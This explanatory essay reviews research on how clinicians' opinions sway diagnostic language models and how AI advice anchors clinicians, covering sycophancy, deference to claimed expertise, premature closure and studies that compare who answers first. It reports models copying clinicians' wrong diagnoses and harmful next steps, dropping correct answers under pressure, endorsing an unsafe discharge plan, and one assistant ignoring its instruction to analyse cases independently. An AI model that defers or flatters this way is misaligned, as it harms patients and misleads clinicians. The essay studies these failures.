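Most configurations repeated fewer steps as the potential harm increased. GPT-4o made little distinction, repeating 89.8% of the mild steps and 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones at least once. Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 39.0% of the mild steps and 11.1% of the potentially fatal ones.

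The middle column looks worse than what a clinician would see, because few people ask the same question 20 times. A step with a 2.5% chance of appearing in any one answer has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 20 answers.

Some of these steps would have appeared without prompting, since a model can recommend an unnecessary scan on its own. Lopez and colleagues compared exposed answers with blind ones. In exposed answers, the average share of the harmful steps that appeared was 34.2 percentage points higher for GPT-4o but at most about half a point higher for Gemini 3 Pro, so hardly any of Gemini 3 Pro's harmful steps came from content steering.

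### Arguing with the model

Clinicians also argue when they disagree. To study this, the researchers continued conversations in which the model had seen the expert view and had listed the correct diagnosis. They asked it to choose the most likely diagnosis. A scripted clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

*Corrigibility* is the share of models' initially wrong answers that switched to the correct diagnosis after a correct argument. *Resilience* is the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct after a wrong argument. The figures below are for arguments with supporting reasons, and the wrong arguments promoted a plausible disease.

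| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience | Correct arguments accepted minus wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 3.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 100.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 93.5% | 25.4% | 18.9 points |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 40.7 points |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 20.1 points |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% | 5.3 points |

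GPT-4o accepted nearly every argument, but GPT-5 with more reasoning rejected most of them. In general, models that were easier to correct were also easier to mislead. GPT-4o even gave up a correct diagnosis 78.5% of the time for diseases that an experienced clinician would not have considered.

More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to move, but whether it made the model better at judging arguments depends on the measure. The gap in the last column shrank by half, but GPT-5 with more reasoning accepted correct arguments about four times as often as wrong ones, compared with about twice as often without reasoning. When it switches, that is fairly good evidence that the clinician is right, but a refusal is only weak evidence that the clinician is wrong because the model usually refuses.

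Which behaviour is preferable depends on how often the clinician is right when the two disagree. Applying the rates above to 100 disagreements gives the number in which the model ends up with the correct diagnosis:

| Clinician is right in | GPT-4o | GPT-5, no reasoning | GPT-5, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 22 | 61 | 80 |
| 50 of 100 | 52 | 70 | 60 |
| 80 of 100 | 81 | 80 | 40 |

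GPT-4o's results almost match the clinician's accuracy, so arguing with it adds practically nothing. In the Microsoft study, when exactly one side was right, it was the physician in at most about 21 of 100 cases, which is close to the top row. A clinician working with a much stronger model mostly needs it to be resilient, although the Microsoft study used a different system and gave physicians no chance to argue.

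Clinicians usually swayed the models more when they gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one and 16.5% when the clinician just asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, switching 42.9% of the time with reasons and 73.9% without. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a smaller reversal, which disappeared at its two largest reasoning settings. Lopez and colleagues suggest that a model may scrutinize stated reasons but accept a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement, though their experiment cannot show what happened inside the model.

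*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in 1.2 million trials of five other models. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, the models gave in 8.7% of the time if the user cited nothing and 5.7% if the user cited several fabricated sources. When the false claim came with the original question, fabricated sources instead raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1%. In two models with readable reasoning, a larger share of the reasoning dealt with the user's claim and evidence when they came as a challenge than when they came with the original question. This supports the scrutiny explanation but doesn't establish it, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

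### Copying or reasoning

Lopez and colleagues concede that their design cannot show why the expert view helped. The correct diagnosis was on the clinician's list. A model might have chosen it because it best explained the findings, or might have copied it along with everything else on the list, and the answer would be the same either way.

Their results give some reason to suspect copying. In the Qwen3 model without reasoning, the share of the clinician's diagnoses that appeared in the answer rose by 48.5 percentage points, and inclusion of the correct diagnosis rose by 44.2. Indiscriminate copying could produce similar rises. But the correct diagnosis was probably included more often than the others to begin with, so it would have had less room to rise.

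A fairer test would consider only diagnoses that were absent from the model's blind answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after seeing the expert's input, a model adds 80% of the correct diagnoses it had missed and 80% of the poor suggestions it had left out. This model is copying the expert. If it added only 20% of the poor suggestions, it would be choosing between good and bad ones.

Researchers could make the test sharper by changing the input:

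- **A mixed list.** The clinician names the correct diagnosis, a plausible alternative, a disease that the findings rule out and a disease that does not exist. A model that adopts all four is copying.
- **A clue without a name.** In the heart-failure case, the clinician might mention being worried about the swollen calf and the recent operation. If a clot then appears on more lists, the model cannot have copied it.
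- **Another patient's list.** Whatever the model takes from a list written for an unrelated case shows how much it copies regardless of fit.
- **Disagreement alone.** The clinician doubts the answer but suggests nothing. This measures how much the model moves when there is nothing to copy.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used several of these inputs with simulated patients. Nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases, and the patient then replied three times without adding any medical facts. Some patients pushed back, believing they had a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ or an invented disease. Others expressed only mild doubt or asked practical questions without objecting.

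When the patient proposed an invented disease, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, adopted it as its leading diagnosis in 50.0% of conversations. A version with further medical training did so in 26.2%, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the patient's belief more often when it was a close alternative, in 15.7% and 10.7% of conversations, so they were evidently not accepting whatever the patient proposed.

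However, a study that counted only how often the AI adopted the patient's diagnosis would miss other changes in the AI's answer. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, usually to something the patient had not suggested. Across all nine models, patients who disagreed without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis 65.0% of the time on average, more often than most of the patients who named one.

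Some of it may not be influence. Luna also changed its answer fairly often when the patient raised no objection, abandoning 19.5% of the diagnoses it had given its top confidence rating. Studies therefore need a second-look baseline for models, as they do for physicians.

These are also the most recent results available here. All the models that Lopez and colleagues tested have successors, and GPT-4o, which produced their most alarming figures, is several generations old. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of two popular assistants in October 2026, did much better than the older open models, but each still lost about 12 points of accuracy on exam-style cases after a patient argued for a close alternative. Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, and the arguments came from patients rather than clinicians, so none of this shows how the newest models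 respond to a physician when they reason at length.

### Claimed expertise

A model might defer more to someone who claims to be a physician. Ping and colleagues tested this by changing only the user's stated role. After answering a medical question correctly, models accepted a false claim from users who said they were physicians 9.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% for laypeople. For the same question and model, the odds of accepting the false claim were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople, 2.19 times as high for medical students and 1.23 times as high for nurses.

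In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) had a user suggest wrong answers to exam questions, with and without first claiming to be a medical expert. They measured how often the model switched from a correct answer to the suggested one, then subtracted an estimate of random switching based on how often it switched to wrong answers nobody had suggested. On a scale from 0 to 1, the claim of expertise raised the score from 0.04 to 0.27 for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 0.03 to 0.06 for GPT-4o. For GPT-5.2, the paper reports 0.17 in one place and at most 0.05 in another.

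The effect also depended on where the claim appeared. It was much smaller when the researchers moved the claim into the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and left only the suggestion in the user's message. An exposure study therefore has to report how and where it introduces the clinician.

Authority does not always have this effect. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o abandoned correct diagnoses especially often in response to appeals to authority. But *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* found that vulnerable users swayed five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, more than authoritative users did. The models gave in to 7.1% of challenges overall and to 19.3% of those from medical students, who had the most success. The studies used different models, questions and wording, so it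 is unclear which of these explains the disagreement.

A physician's opinion deserves more weight than a layperson's, so even a clear authority effect would not show that a model defers too much. The users in these experiments argued only for wrong answers, which makes all deference look like a mistake. To judge whether the model defers too much to experts, a study would also have to vary the user's role when users argue for correct answers, and report corrigibility and resilience for each role.

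### Slanted accounts

Exposure experiments usually hold the patient's findings fixed, but the person typing also decides what to emphasise. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) studied this with simulated patients and 1,273 exam questions. The models had to obtain the facts over three rounds of conversation instead of reading a vignette. In the biased version, the patient believed in a wrong diagnosis, stressed the facts that supported it and played down the rest without omitting them.

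Accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 39.0 for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, which dropped from 64% to 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options. The other four models fell in between. All six models are now old. Between 47% and 81% of their errors matched the patient's belief, compared with the one third that Zuo and colleagues expect by chance. That baseline is probably too low, because they chose the most tempting wrong option as the patient's belief, and models would pick it fairly often even if the patient hadn't mentioned it.

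Telling the models to watch for bias gave inconsistent results, and telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects recovered only 2.5 to 5.5 points. It seemed to work far better to have one model interview the patient and another, the reasoning model o1-mini, make the diagnosis from the conversation. With ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo as the interviewer, accuracy with biased patients rose from 25.0% to 63.7%, which reportedly recovered 99% of the loss.

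Much of that recovery comes from o1-mini diagnosing more accurately in general, since it improved accuracy with unbiased patients too. Measuring how well the arrangement protects against bias requires comparing biased and unbiased patients under that same arrangement.

| Interviewer | Accuracy lost to bias when the interviewer decides | Accuracy lost to bias when o1-mini decides |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.0 points | 14.8 points |
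| GPT-4o-mini | 22.0 points | 10.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 points | 12.4 points |
| o1-mini | | 2.1 points |

With biased patients, o1-mini lost only 2.1 points when it conducted the interview itself, but between 5.5 and 14.8 points when it read an interview conducted by one of six other models. The patient's bias seems to have reached o1-mini through the transcript, perhaps because the weaker interviewers reinforced the patient's belief or failed to ask about facts that contradicted it. A second model that reads the first one's conversation is not independent of it, even if it appears to be.

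### A model's own premature closure

A model can also commit to an answer too early without any pressure from an expert. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines premature closure as committing to an answer when the safer response would be to ask for more information, abstain, refuse or refer the patient to urgent care. In one test, the researchers removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and allowed the models to abstain, but five models still chose an answer about 70% of the time on average. On one exam, Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 81% of the questions and GPT-5.4 for 64%.

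Exam questions nearly always have a right answer, so this test may partly measure how strongly models tend to treat a question as having one. The open-ended results are closer to clinical use. When a question lacked important context, the models answered too readily in 73% to 96% of cases if it showed no obvious sign of danger, and in 5% to 36% if it suggested an emergency. The heart-failure case falls between these, since the patient is clearly ill but there is a familiar explanation.

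A prompt that encouraged abstaining, asking and referring lowered the rate on the altered exam questions from about 70% to 48%. Four of the five models lost only about one point of accuracy on ordinary questions. The fifth, Grok 3, lost more but improved most on the altered questions.

Handler and colleagues also used 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. In one, the physician described a five-year-old with typical signs of appendicitis, then told the model to write discharge notes with antibiotics and a follow-up the next morning. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 endorsed the plan, with or without the safety prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The endorsements could reflect premature closure or obedience to the person who wrote the plan. To find out which, a researcher could give the models the same findings without the discharge instruction. If they then recommended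 a surgical consultation, the instruction caused the error.

### Reducing the influence

Lopez and colleagues tried several remedies that do not require retraining a model. The simplest was to precede the clinician's list with a statement that the clinician was not confident in it. They also tried a system prompt that described the user as inexperienced, and a combination of the two. They tested these prompts on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

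Without a corrective prompt, the misleading view lowered the rate at which GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. All three prompts closed the gap for both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With stated uncertainty, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 73.0%, slightly above the 70.5% it achieved alone. None of the models lost the benefit of the expert view. The prompts improved the ranking less, and only Claude put the correct diagnosis first noticeably more often.

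The prompts also made models much less likely to repeat mild and moderate harmful steps in most of their answers. Results for potentially fatal steps were less reassuring. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of them at least once without a remedy and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one. The reported percentages imply that there were only 27 such steps, so the rise from 40.7% to 51.9% amounts to three steps and could be chance.

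The researchers did not repeat the arguments with these prompts, so it is unclear whether stated uncertainty would also make a model dismiss a clinician who is right. If an interface adds a statement of uncertainty to every message, the model can no longer distinguish a doubtful clinician from a confident one. Asking clinicians how sure they are would preserve that information.

More reasoning reduced the harm in some models. The misleading view lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. But with more reasoning, GPT-5's corrigibility also fell from 86.4% to 26.3%, and its answers became slower and more expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern in how reasoning affected the harm.

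The third remedy is to ask the model the same question many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. It also discarded 20.5% of the helpful steps from the expert view and kept 73.1%.

The reduction looks larger than it would be in practice, because 32.1% is the share that appeared anywhere in 20 answers, and a clinician normally reads one. The published counts imply that a given potentially fatal step would appear in a single answer between 4% and 19% of the time on average, so filtering could help a great deal or not at all. For moderate harm, the single-answer range is 14% to 39%, and the filter leaves 23%. A vote can also make things worse, because a step that appears in 60% of the answers will always pass it.

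Voting also fails when a model consistently copies the clinician, because the model has seen the clinician's view each time it answers. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps after filtering. For models that conform this strongly, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for a blind answer before sharing any opinion. This keeps the clinician's opinion from influencing the model's first answer, but a clinician who has not yet settled on a diagnosis may then anchor on the model's answer.

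## Comparing expert-first and AI-first orders

Whichever side answers first can anchor the other, so choosing an order seems to mean choosing between the two kinds of anchoring.

A third arrangement avoids choosing between the two orders. The physician writes down a diagnosis, the software sends the model only the patient's findings, and neither answer is revealed until both exist. *Diagnostic Teammate*, a demonstration tool, works this way. It calls the model twice, so that the model lists its diagnoses before receiving the clinician's list, and then combines the two lists.

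| Order | Expert commits before seeing the AI's answer | AI sees the expert's answer before giving its own |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | No | No |
| Expert first | Yes | Yes |
| Separate answers | Yes | No |

When the AI answers first, its answer is blind (M0), but there is no record of what the expert would have concluded alone (E0). When the expert answers first, E0 is recorded, but the AI's answer is an exposed one (M1). Getting both E0 and M0 requires the expert and the AI to answer separately.

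An expert who asks the AI first may already have an opinion. An experienced physician may think of heart failure within seconds of reading the findings, and we know only that they have not written it down.

### A randomised trial of two orders

Everett and colleagues compared the AI-first and expert-first orders in 70 US physicians, including 39 residents, who were still training in their specialty. The physicians joined online sessions in groups of up to five. The researchers randomised sessions rather than individuals, which put 27 physicians in the AI-first group and 43 in the expert-first group. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, the same ones Goh and colleagues had used.

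Physicians in the expert-first group first wrote their answers using conventional resources such as medical databases and Google. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the assistant, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. Physicians in the AI-first group pasted the vignette into the assistant at the start and could use its output while writing their answers. In both groups, the assistant could also produce a synthesis table showing whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique of each.

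| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Expert first | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders was 3.0 percentage points in favour of AI first, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of expert first to 7.6 in favour of AI first. Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The data are consistent with a real advantage of 5 points for AI first, so they do not show that the two orders work equally well.

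The 75% is the expert-first physicians' score before they consulted the AI, not the score of a third randomised group. Their gain of 6.8 points therefore includes any improvement they would have made just by looking at the case again. The AI-first group's gain of 9.9 points is measured against different physicians, who may have been better or worse to begin with. The two groups did differ in some ways. For example, 56% of the AI-first physicians worked at one Boston hospital, compared with 35% of the expert-first physicians.

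The two groups differed most clearly on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these, or about a third of a point out of four. The groups scored almost the same on listing evidence for and against each diagnosis.

An advantage in the decisions that reach the patient would matter more than one in the supporting arguments, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared these scores with a t-test, which treats every case as a separate observation, although each physician contributed between three and four cases on average. Suppose that scores from the same physician have a correlation of 0.2. The standard error then grows by a factor of

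√(1 + (3.6 − 1) × 0.2) ≈ 1.23,

and the reported p-value of 0.026 rises to about 0.07. Randomising by session could weaken the result further, while adjusting for the difficulty of each case could strengthen it. The actionable score was also one of several secondary outcomes, and one of those is more likely to cross the usual threshold by luck than a single planned test would be.

Consulting the AI second still helped. After the expert-first physicians read the assistant's analysis, their actionable scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

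### What the 3% figure compares

The researcher who ran the sessions noticed that in some transcripts the assistant seemed to ignore its instruction to analyse the case independently. In an unplanned check prompted by this, Everett and colleagues sampled 29 encounters from each group, covering two of the six vignettes, and used GPT-4o to count how many of a clinician's items reappeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis.

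| Complete overlap | AI first | Expert first |
|---|---|---|
| All of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list | 3% | 48% |
| All of the clinician's next steps appeared in the AI's list | 24% | 52% |

Everett and colleagues hypothesise that clinicians in the AI-first group anchored on the AI in turn, but the 3% match rate seems to contradict this. If the clinicians had anchored on the AI's list, their diagnoses should have matched it much more often.

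The contradiction disappears because, according to the paper's methods, the clinicians' answers in both columns came from the expert-first group. For the AI-first column, the researchers compared lists that the AI had produced blind with the initial answers of expert-first physicians, who had not seen any AI output, so neither had influenced the other. The 3% is therefore the overlap to expect when a physician and this AI work independently, and it is not evidence for or against anchoring in physicians.

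This makes the comparison a more useful measure of the expert's influence on the model, because the 3% is the blind baseline and the 48% is the result after exposure. The percentages correspond to 1 and 14 of 29 encounters, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Two vignettes are a narrow basis for a general estimate, but Lopez and colleagues found an even larger rise when they replayed the trial's inputs.

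The overlap also reduced what the physicians could learn. If three of the assistant's five diagnoses repeated the physician's own, only two could be new. In 28 of the 29 blind comparisons, at least three of the five would have been new to the physician.

The overlap analysis did not include the AI-first physicians' answers, so it cannot show whether they anchored on the AI. Testing that would require comparing their final lists with the AI lists they had read. Even a very high match would not prove anchoring, because physicians who score 75% could have good reason to adopt answers from an AI that scores 87% alone. Anchoring would be clearer in cases where the AI was wrong and the findings gave physicians enough reason to reject its answer.

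So the trial provides direct evidence that the AI took up the clinicians' answers, and it leaves anchoring in the other direction untested.

### Several differences in one comparison

The order of answering sounds like a single variable, but changing it changed much else about how these physicians worked.

| | AI first | Expert first |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's answer before seeing the AI's | None recorded | Recorded |
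| AI's initial analysis | Blind | Usually exposed |
| Physician's chances to answer | One | Two |
| Synthesis of both views | Optional | Meant to appear automatically |
| Physicians who entered only the required text | 11% | 33% |
| Mean time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The expert-first procedure also went wrong more often. Six physicians did not follow it in every case, and some of them pasted in only the vignette, so the assistant gave them a blind answer instead of an exposed one. Without those six, the average time per case rises to 723 seconds. The assistant left out the synthesis in 10% of expert-first cases.

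These differences make the scores hard to interpret. Unaided physicians scored 12 points below the AI alone. The AI-first group scored about 10 points higher than unaided physicians, and the expert-first group about 7 points higher. The expert-first physicians may have gained less because they defended what they had already written. Or they may have been just as willing to learn, but the assistant repeated their ideas and gave them less new information.

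The missing piece is the score that physicians would have reached with separate answers. Call it X. The difference between the two orders then splits into two parts:

AI first − expert first = (AI first − X) + (X − expert first).

The term (AI first − X) is the effect of letting physicians see a blind answer before they commit. The term (X − expert first) is the loss from showing the AI their opinion. Either can be positive or negative, as two invented values of X show.

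| Score with separate answers (X) | Effect of seeing the AI's answer before committing | Cost of showing the AI the physician's opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | −3 | 6 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | −2 | 3 |

Both rows reproduce the result of Everett and colleagues' trial, but they imply different practices. If X is 88%, physicians should commit to an answer first and keep it from the AI. If X is 80%, they should read the AI's answer before writing their own, and those who have already committed should share their answer with the AI. Only a trial that varies what the AI is shown while holding the order fixed could distinguish the two cases.

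### Order without the expert's influence on the AI

An image-reading AI works from the image and never sees the radiologist's opinion, so that opinion can't influence its answer, whoever goes first. Radiology experiments can therefore isolate the effect of having radiologists commit to an answer before they see the AI's, by comparing this procedure with one that shows them the AI's answer first.

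In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran such an experiment with veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. The radiologists looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with the image. Eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the assessment, and could then revise them.

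Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the group that committed to an answer first. The difference looks trivial partly because most findings were absent from most images, and everyone agreed on many of the absences. Radiologists reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged as present if they saw the flag at the start, and 65% if they had committed first.

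Radiologists could agree with a flag simply because the finding was visible. Fogliato and colleagues used the AI's confidence scores to separate this from the flag's influence. The AI flagged only findings that scored at least 60%. A finding scored at 59% is almost as likely to be real as one scored at 61%, so if radiologists report the flagged one much more often, the flag itself has probably influenced them. The estimated jump in reporting at the threshold was 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 in the expert-first group.

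The flag probably didn't cause all of those 11 points, because the radiologists who committed first rarely changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, and only 47 of those revisions added a finding that the AI had flagged. Those 47 additions account for about 4 points across the roughly 1,160 flagged findings. Unless they clustered just above the threshold, part of the jump must reflect differences between the findings themselves. The 13-point gap between the groups is a better guide to how much more the flag influenced radiologists who saw it at the start.

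The extra influence cut both ways. On findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to disagree least, accuracy depended on whether the AI was right:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 96% | 62% |
| Committed first | 94% | 66% |

Radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were 2 percentage points less accurate when the AI was right and 4 points more accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, committing first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings. This AI was wrong on 6%, and the AI-first group was slightly more accurate overall, at 91% against 90%. With 19 radiologists, none of these small differences in accuracy is reliable.

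The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer probably changed their minds too rarely. They kept their answer in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. Each finding was either present or absent, so exactly one side was right in any disagreement. Each side's overall accuracy and their rate of agreement imply that the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements that remained. A majority vote of other radiologists determined which answer counted as right. That standard is imperfect, but it doesn't justify keeping 95% of one's answers.

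Committing first also seemed to make radiologists less troubled by disagreement with the AI. They were less likely than the AI-first group to say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion when the AI disagreed, and they rated the AI as less useful. However, the order made little difference for findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of these flagged findings when they saw the AI first and 65% when they committed first. For the other flagged findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. They made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs to be replicated.

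### Why committing does not always entrench people

People who commit to an answer first can still change it often after seeing the AI's. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's diagnosis and answered again. They disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and adopted its answer in 79% of those. Even the professors did so in 66%. The clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had given the same correct diagnosis as the clinician, so at most 13 could have come from following a wrong suggestion.

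The tasks differed in ways that might explain why one group revised 5% of its disagreements and the other 79%. The veterinary radiologists filled in a form with 33 findings per image, each preset to "no", and had to reopen this long list to change one answer. The ear clinicians reconsidered one main diagnosis. They also had more to gain from revising, since their first diagnosis was wrong in at least 384 of 1,300 assessments, and 96% of the diagnoses they adopted from the AI were correct. An expert's readiness to revise seems to depend heavily on the task, the interface and the quality of the advice, so a hospital can't assume a commitment step will have the same effect everywhere.

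The ear study had no AI-first group, so it can't show the effect of committing to an answer before seeing the AI's output. This gap is common, and *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) has it too. Clinicians assessing throat disease always gave their own answer before using a voice-based AI. The paper acknowledges that a fixed order cannot fully separate the AI's influence from the effects of reassessing the case or anchoring on the first answer.

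Comparing the two orders is also difficult when different people work in each. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that accuracy rose substantially both when physicians diagnosed first and when they used the AI from the start. But the physicians who diagnosed first were junior specialists, while those who used the AI from the start included residents, so any difference between the groups could be due to seniority as well as order.

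Pooling many studies does not remove such differences. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes a review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment worked better than a sequential hand-off. That fits the small AI-first advantages in the two experiments on order. However, the reviewed studies also differ in their tasks, users and systems, any of which could produce the same pattern.

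### Committing first as a safeguard

Many people nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit first. Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode, in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, advises clinicians to form an assessment before consulting AI and asks developers to build that opportunity into their software. The rationale is that a physician who has already thought about the swollen calf is less likely to forget it when the assistant's list starts with heart failure, and a written answer makes any later change visible.

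Forensic scientists use a stricter version of this practice, called sequential unmasking. An examiner analyses the trace from the crime scene and records the result before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner then receives other information about the case in stages, only if needed, and documents any change of mind.

The procedure is meant to prevent errors like one the FBI made in 2004, when its examiners wrongly matched a blurred fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners noticed real similarities between the prints and then began to see details in the blurred print that were present only in Mayfield's. If they had been held to a description of the blurred print written before the comparison, they would have had a fixed record to check those details against.

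The case for withholding information is stronger in forensics than in medicine. A suspect's confession has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match, so an examiner loses nothing by not knowing about it. An AI's diagnosis usually does bear on the patient's condition, so a physician should see it and sometimes change their mind. Medicine can still adopt the forensic habit of recording a judgement before seeing the advice and documenting any later change.

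There is only weak evidence that physicians are more accurate when they commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Schlicker and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians listen to recorded heart sounds with help from an AI that grew less reliable. According to Bihorac, recording their own judgement first did not improve physicians' overall accuracy. This was a demanding test, because a safeguard against bad advice should help most when the advice is getting worse.

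But an overall average could hide two opposite effects. By Fogliato and colleagues' figures, committing first does slight harm when an AI is mostly right and helps when it is wrong more than a third of the time. If the AI's error rate rises past a third during an experiment, the early losses and later gains can cancel out. Committing may also have had no effect at all. A physician who cannot recognise a heart murmur, for example, has no sound first judgement to fall back on, even after writing down a guess.

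Under either explanation, the safeguard can only preserve a correct answer that the expert already has. It also does more harm when the AI is more accurate. In the Microsoft study, the system was right at least 3.8 times as often as the physician when exactly one of them was right. Physicians who committed to their answers first and then kept 95% of them would lose nearly all of that advantage.

Another argument for committing first is that physicians who always start from the AI's answer may stop learning to diagnose without it. Bihorac describes a trial in which some fourth-year medical students in China could ask an AI for answers, while others used an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 14.4% of the students who had been able to ask for answers from the start solved a difficult case, compared with 24.6% of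 those who had started with the reasoning questions. But only 9% of the students who had worked without any AI solved it. The benefit evidently didn't come from having to reach a diagnosis alone, so a form that only requires an answer before the AI responds may teach very little.

### Keeping the first answer private

Brode's advice, as Bihorac reports it, covers when to form an opinion but not whether to share it with the AI. The physician in the heart-failure case followed the advice but gained nothing from it, because the physician had included the opinion in the message to the AI.

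Having the expert answer first can protect both the expert's judgement and the AI's only if the AI doesn't see that answer before giving its own. Telling the model to ignore the physician's answer often failed in Everett and colleagues' trial, so the software should send the case in a separate call that omits it. The model can still consider the physician's reasoning afterward, when it compares the two answers.

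If the physician in the heart-failure case and the AI had answered separately, the physician might have faced an open disagreement instead of being reassured by an AI that repeated the physician's own view. Disagreement helps only if it leads to action, such as a scan or a call to a colleague, and the veterinary radiologists mostly didn't act on theirs. Bihorac suggests that a hospital buying a diagnostic tool ask for a demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an impression of the same case before either sees the other's, and then watch what happens when they disagree.

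## Following the influence over several turns

Even if a physician and an assistant begin with independent answers, those answers stop being independent once they exchange them. Each then responds to a view that its own earlier answers have influenced. The physician in the heart-failure case might read the list, reply that clear lungs are odd for heart failure, read the revised list and write again. By its third reply, the assistant is responding to a physician who has partly adopted its earlier answers, which already partly reflected the physician's views.

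### A simple averaging model

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described how a group can reach a consensus if each member repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's. When the group is one expert and one model, on each turn the expert moves a share *a* of the way toward the model's probability, and the model moves a share *b* of the way toward the expert's. The share *a* is the weight of advice.

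Suppose the expert's initial estimate of the probability of heart failure is 0.8 and the model's is 0.2. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, the expert's estimate first falls by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the model's first rises by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The table also shows the result of swapping the two shares.

| | Expert (a = 0.3) | Model (b = 0.6) | Expert (a = 0.6) | Model (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
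| After one turn | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| After two turns | 0.602 | 0.596 | 0.404 | 0.398 |
| Eventually | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Each turn multiplies the gap between them by 1 − a − b, which is 0.1 in both cases, so they agree equally fast. They settle at

(b × expert's start + a × model's start) / (a + b).

This follows because the sum b × expert + a × model never changes. The expert moves by a × gap and the model by b × gap in the opposite direction, so the weighted changes cancel. With the first pair of shares, the result is (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.60. With the second, it is 0.40. A physician who treats whichever condition seems more likely would treat heart failure after one conversation and look for a clot after the other.

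In the table, both sides move at once, but in a chat they alternate, so the outcome depends on who moves first. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, they settle at 0.70 if the model reads the expert's 0.8 before giving its first answer, and at 0.55 if the expert first reads the model's blind answer of 0.2. A blind first answer can therefore affect the outcome even when the two sides then talk until they agree.

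### What the final agreement hides

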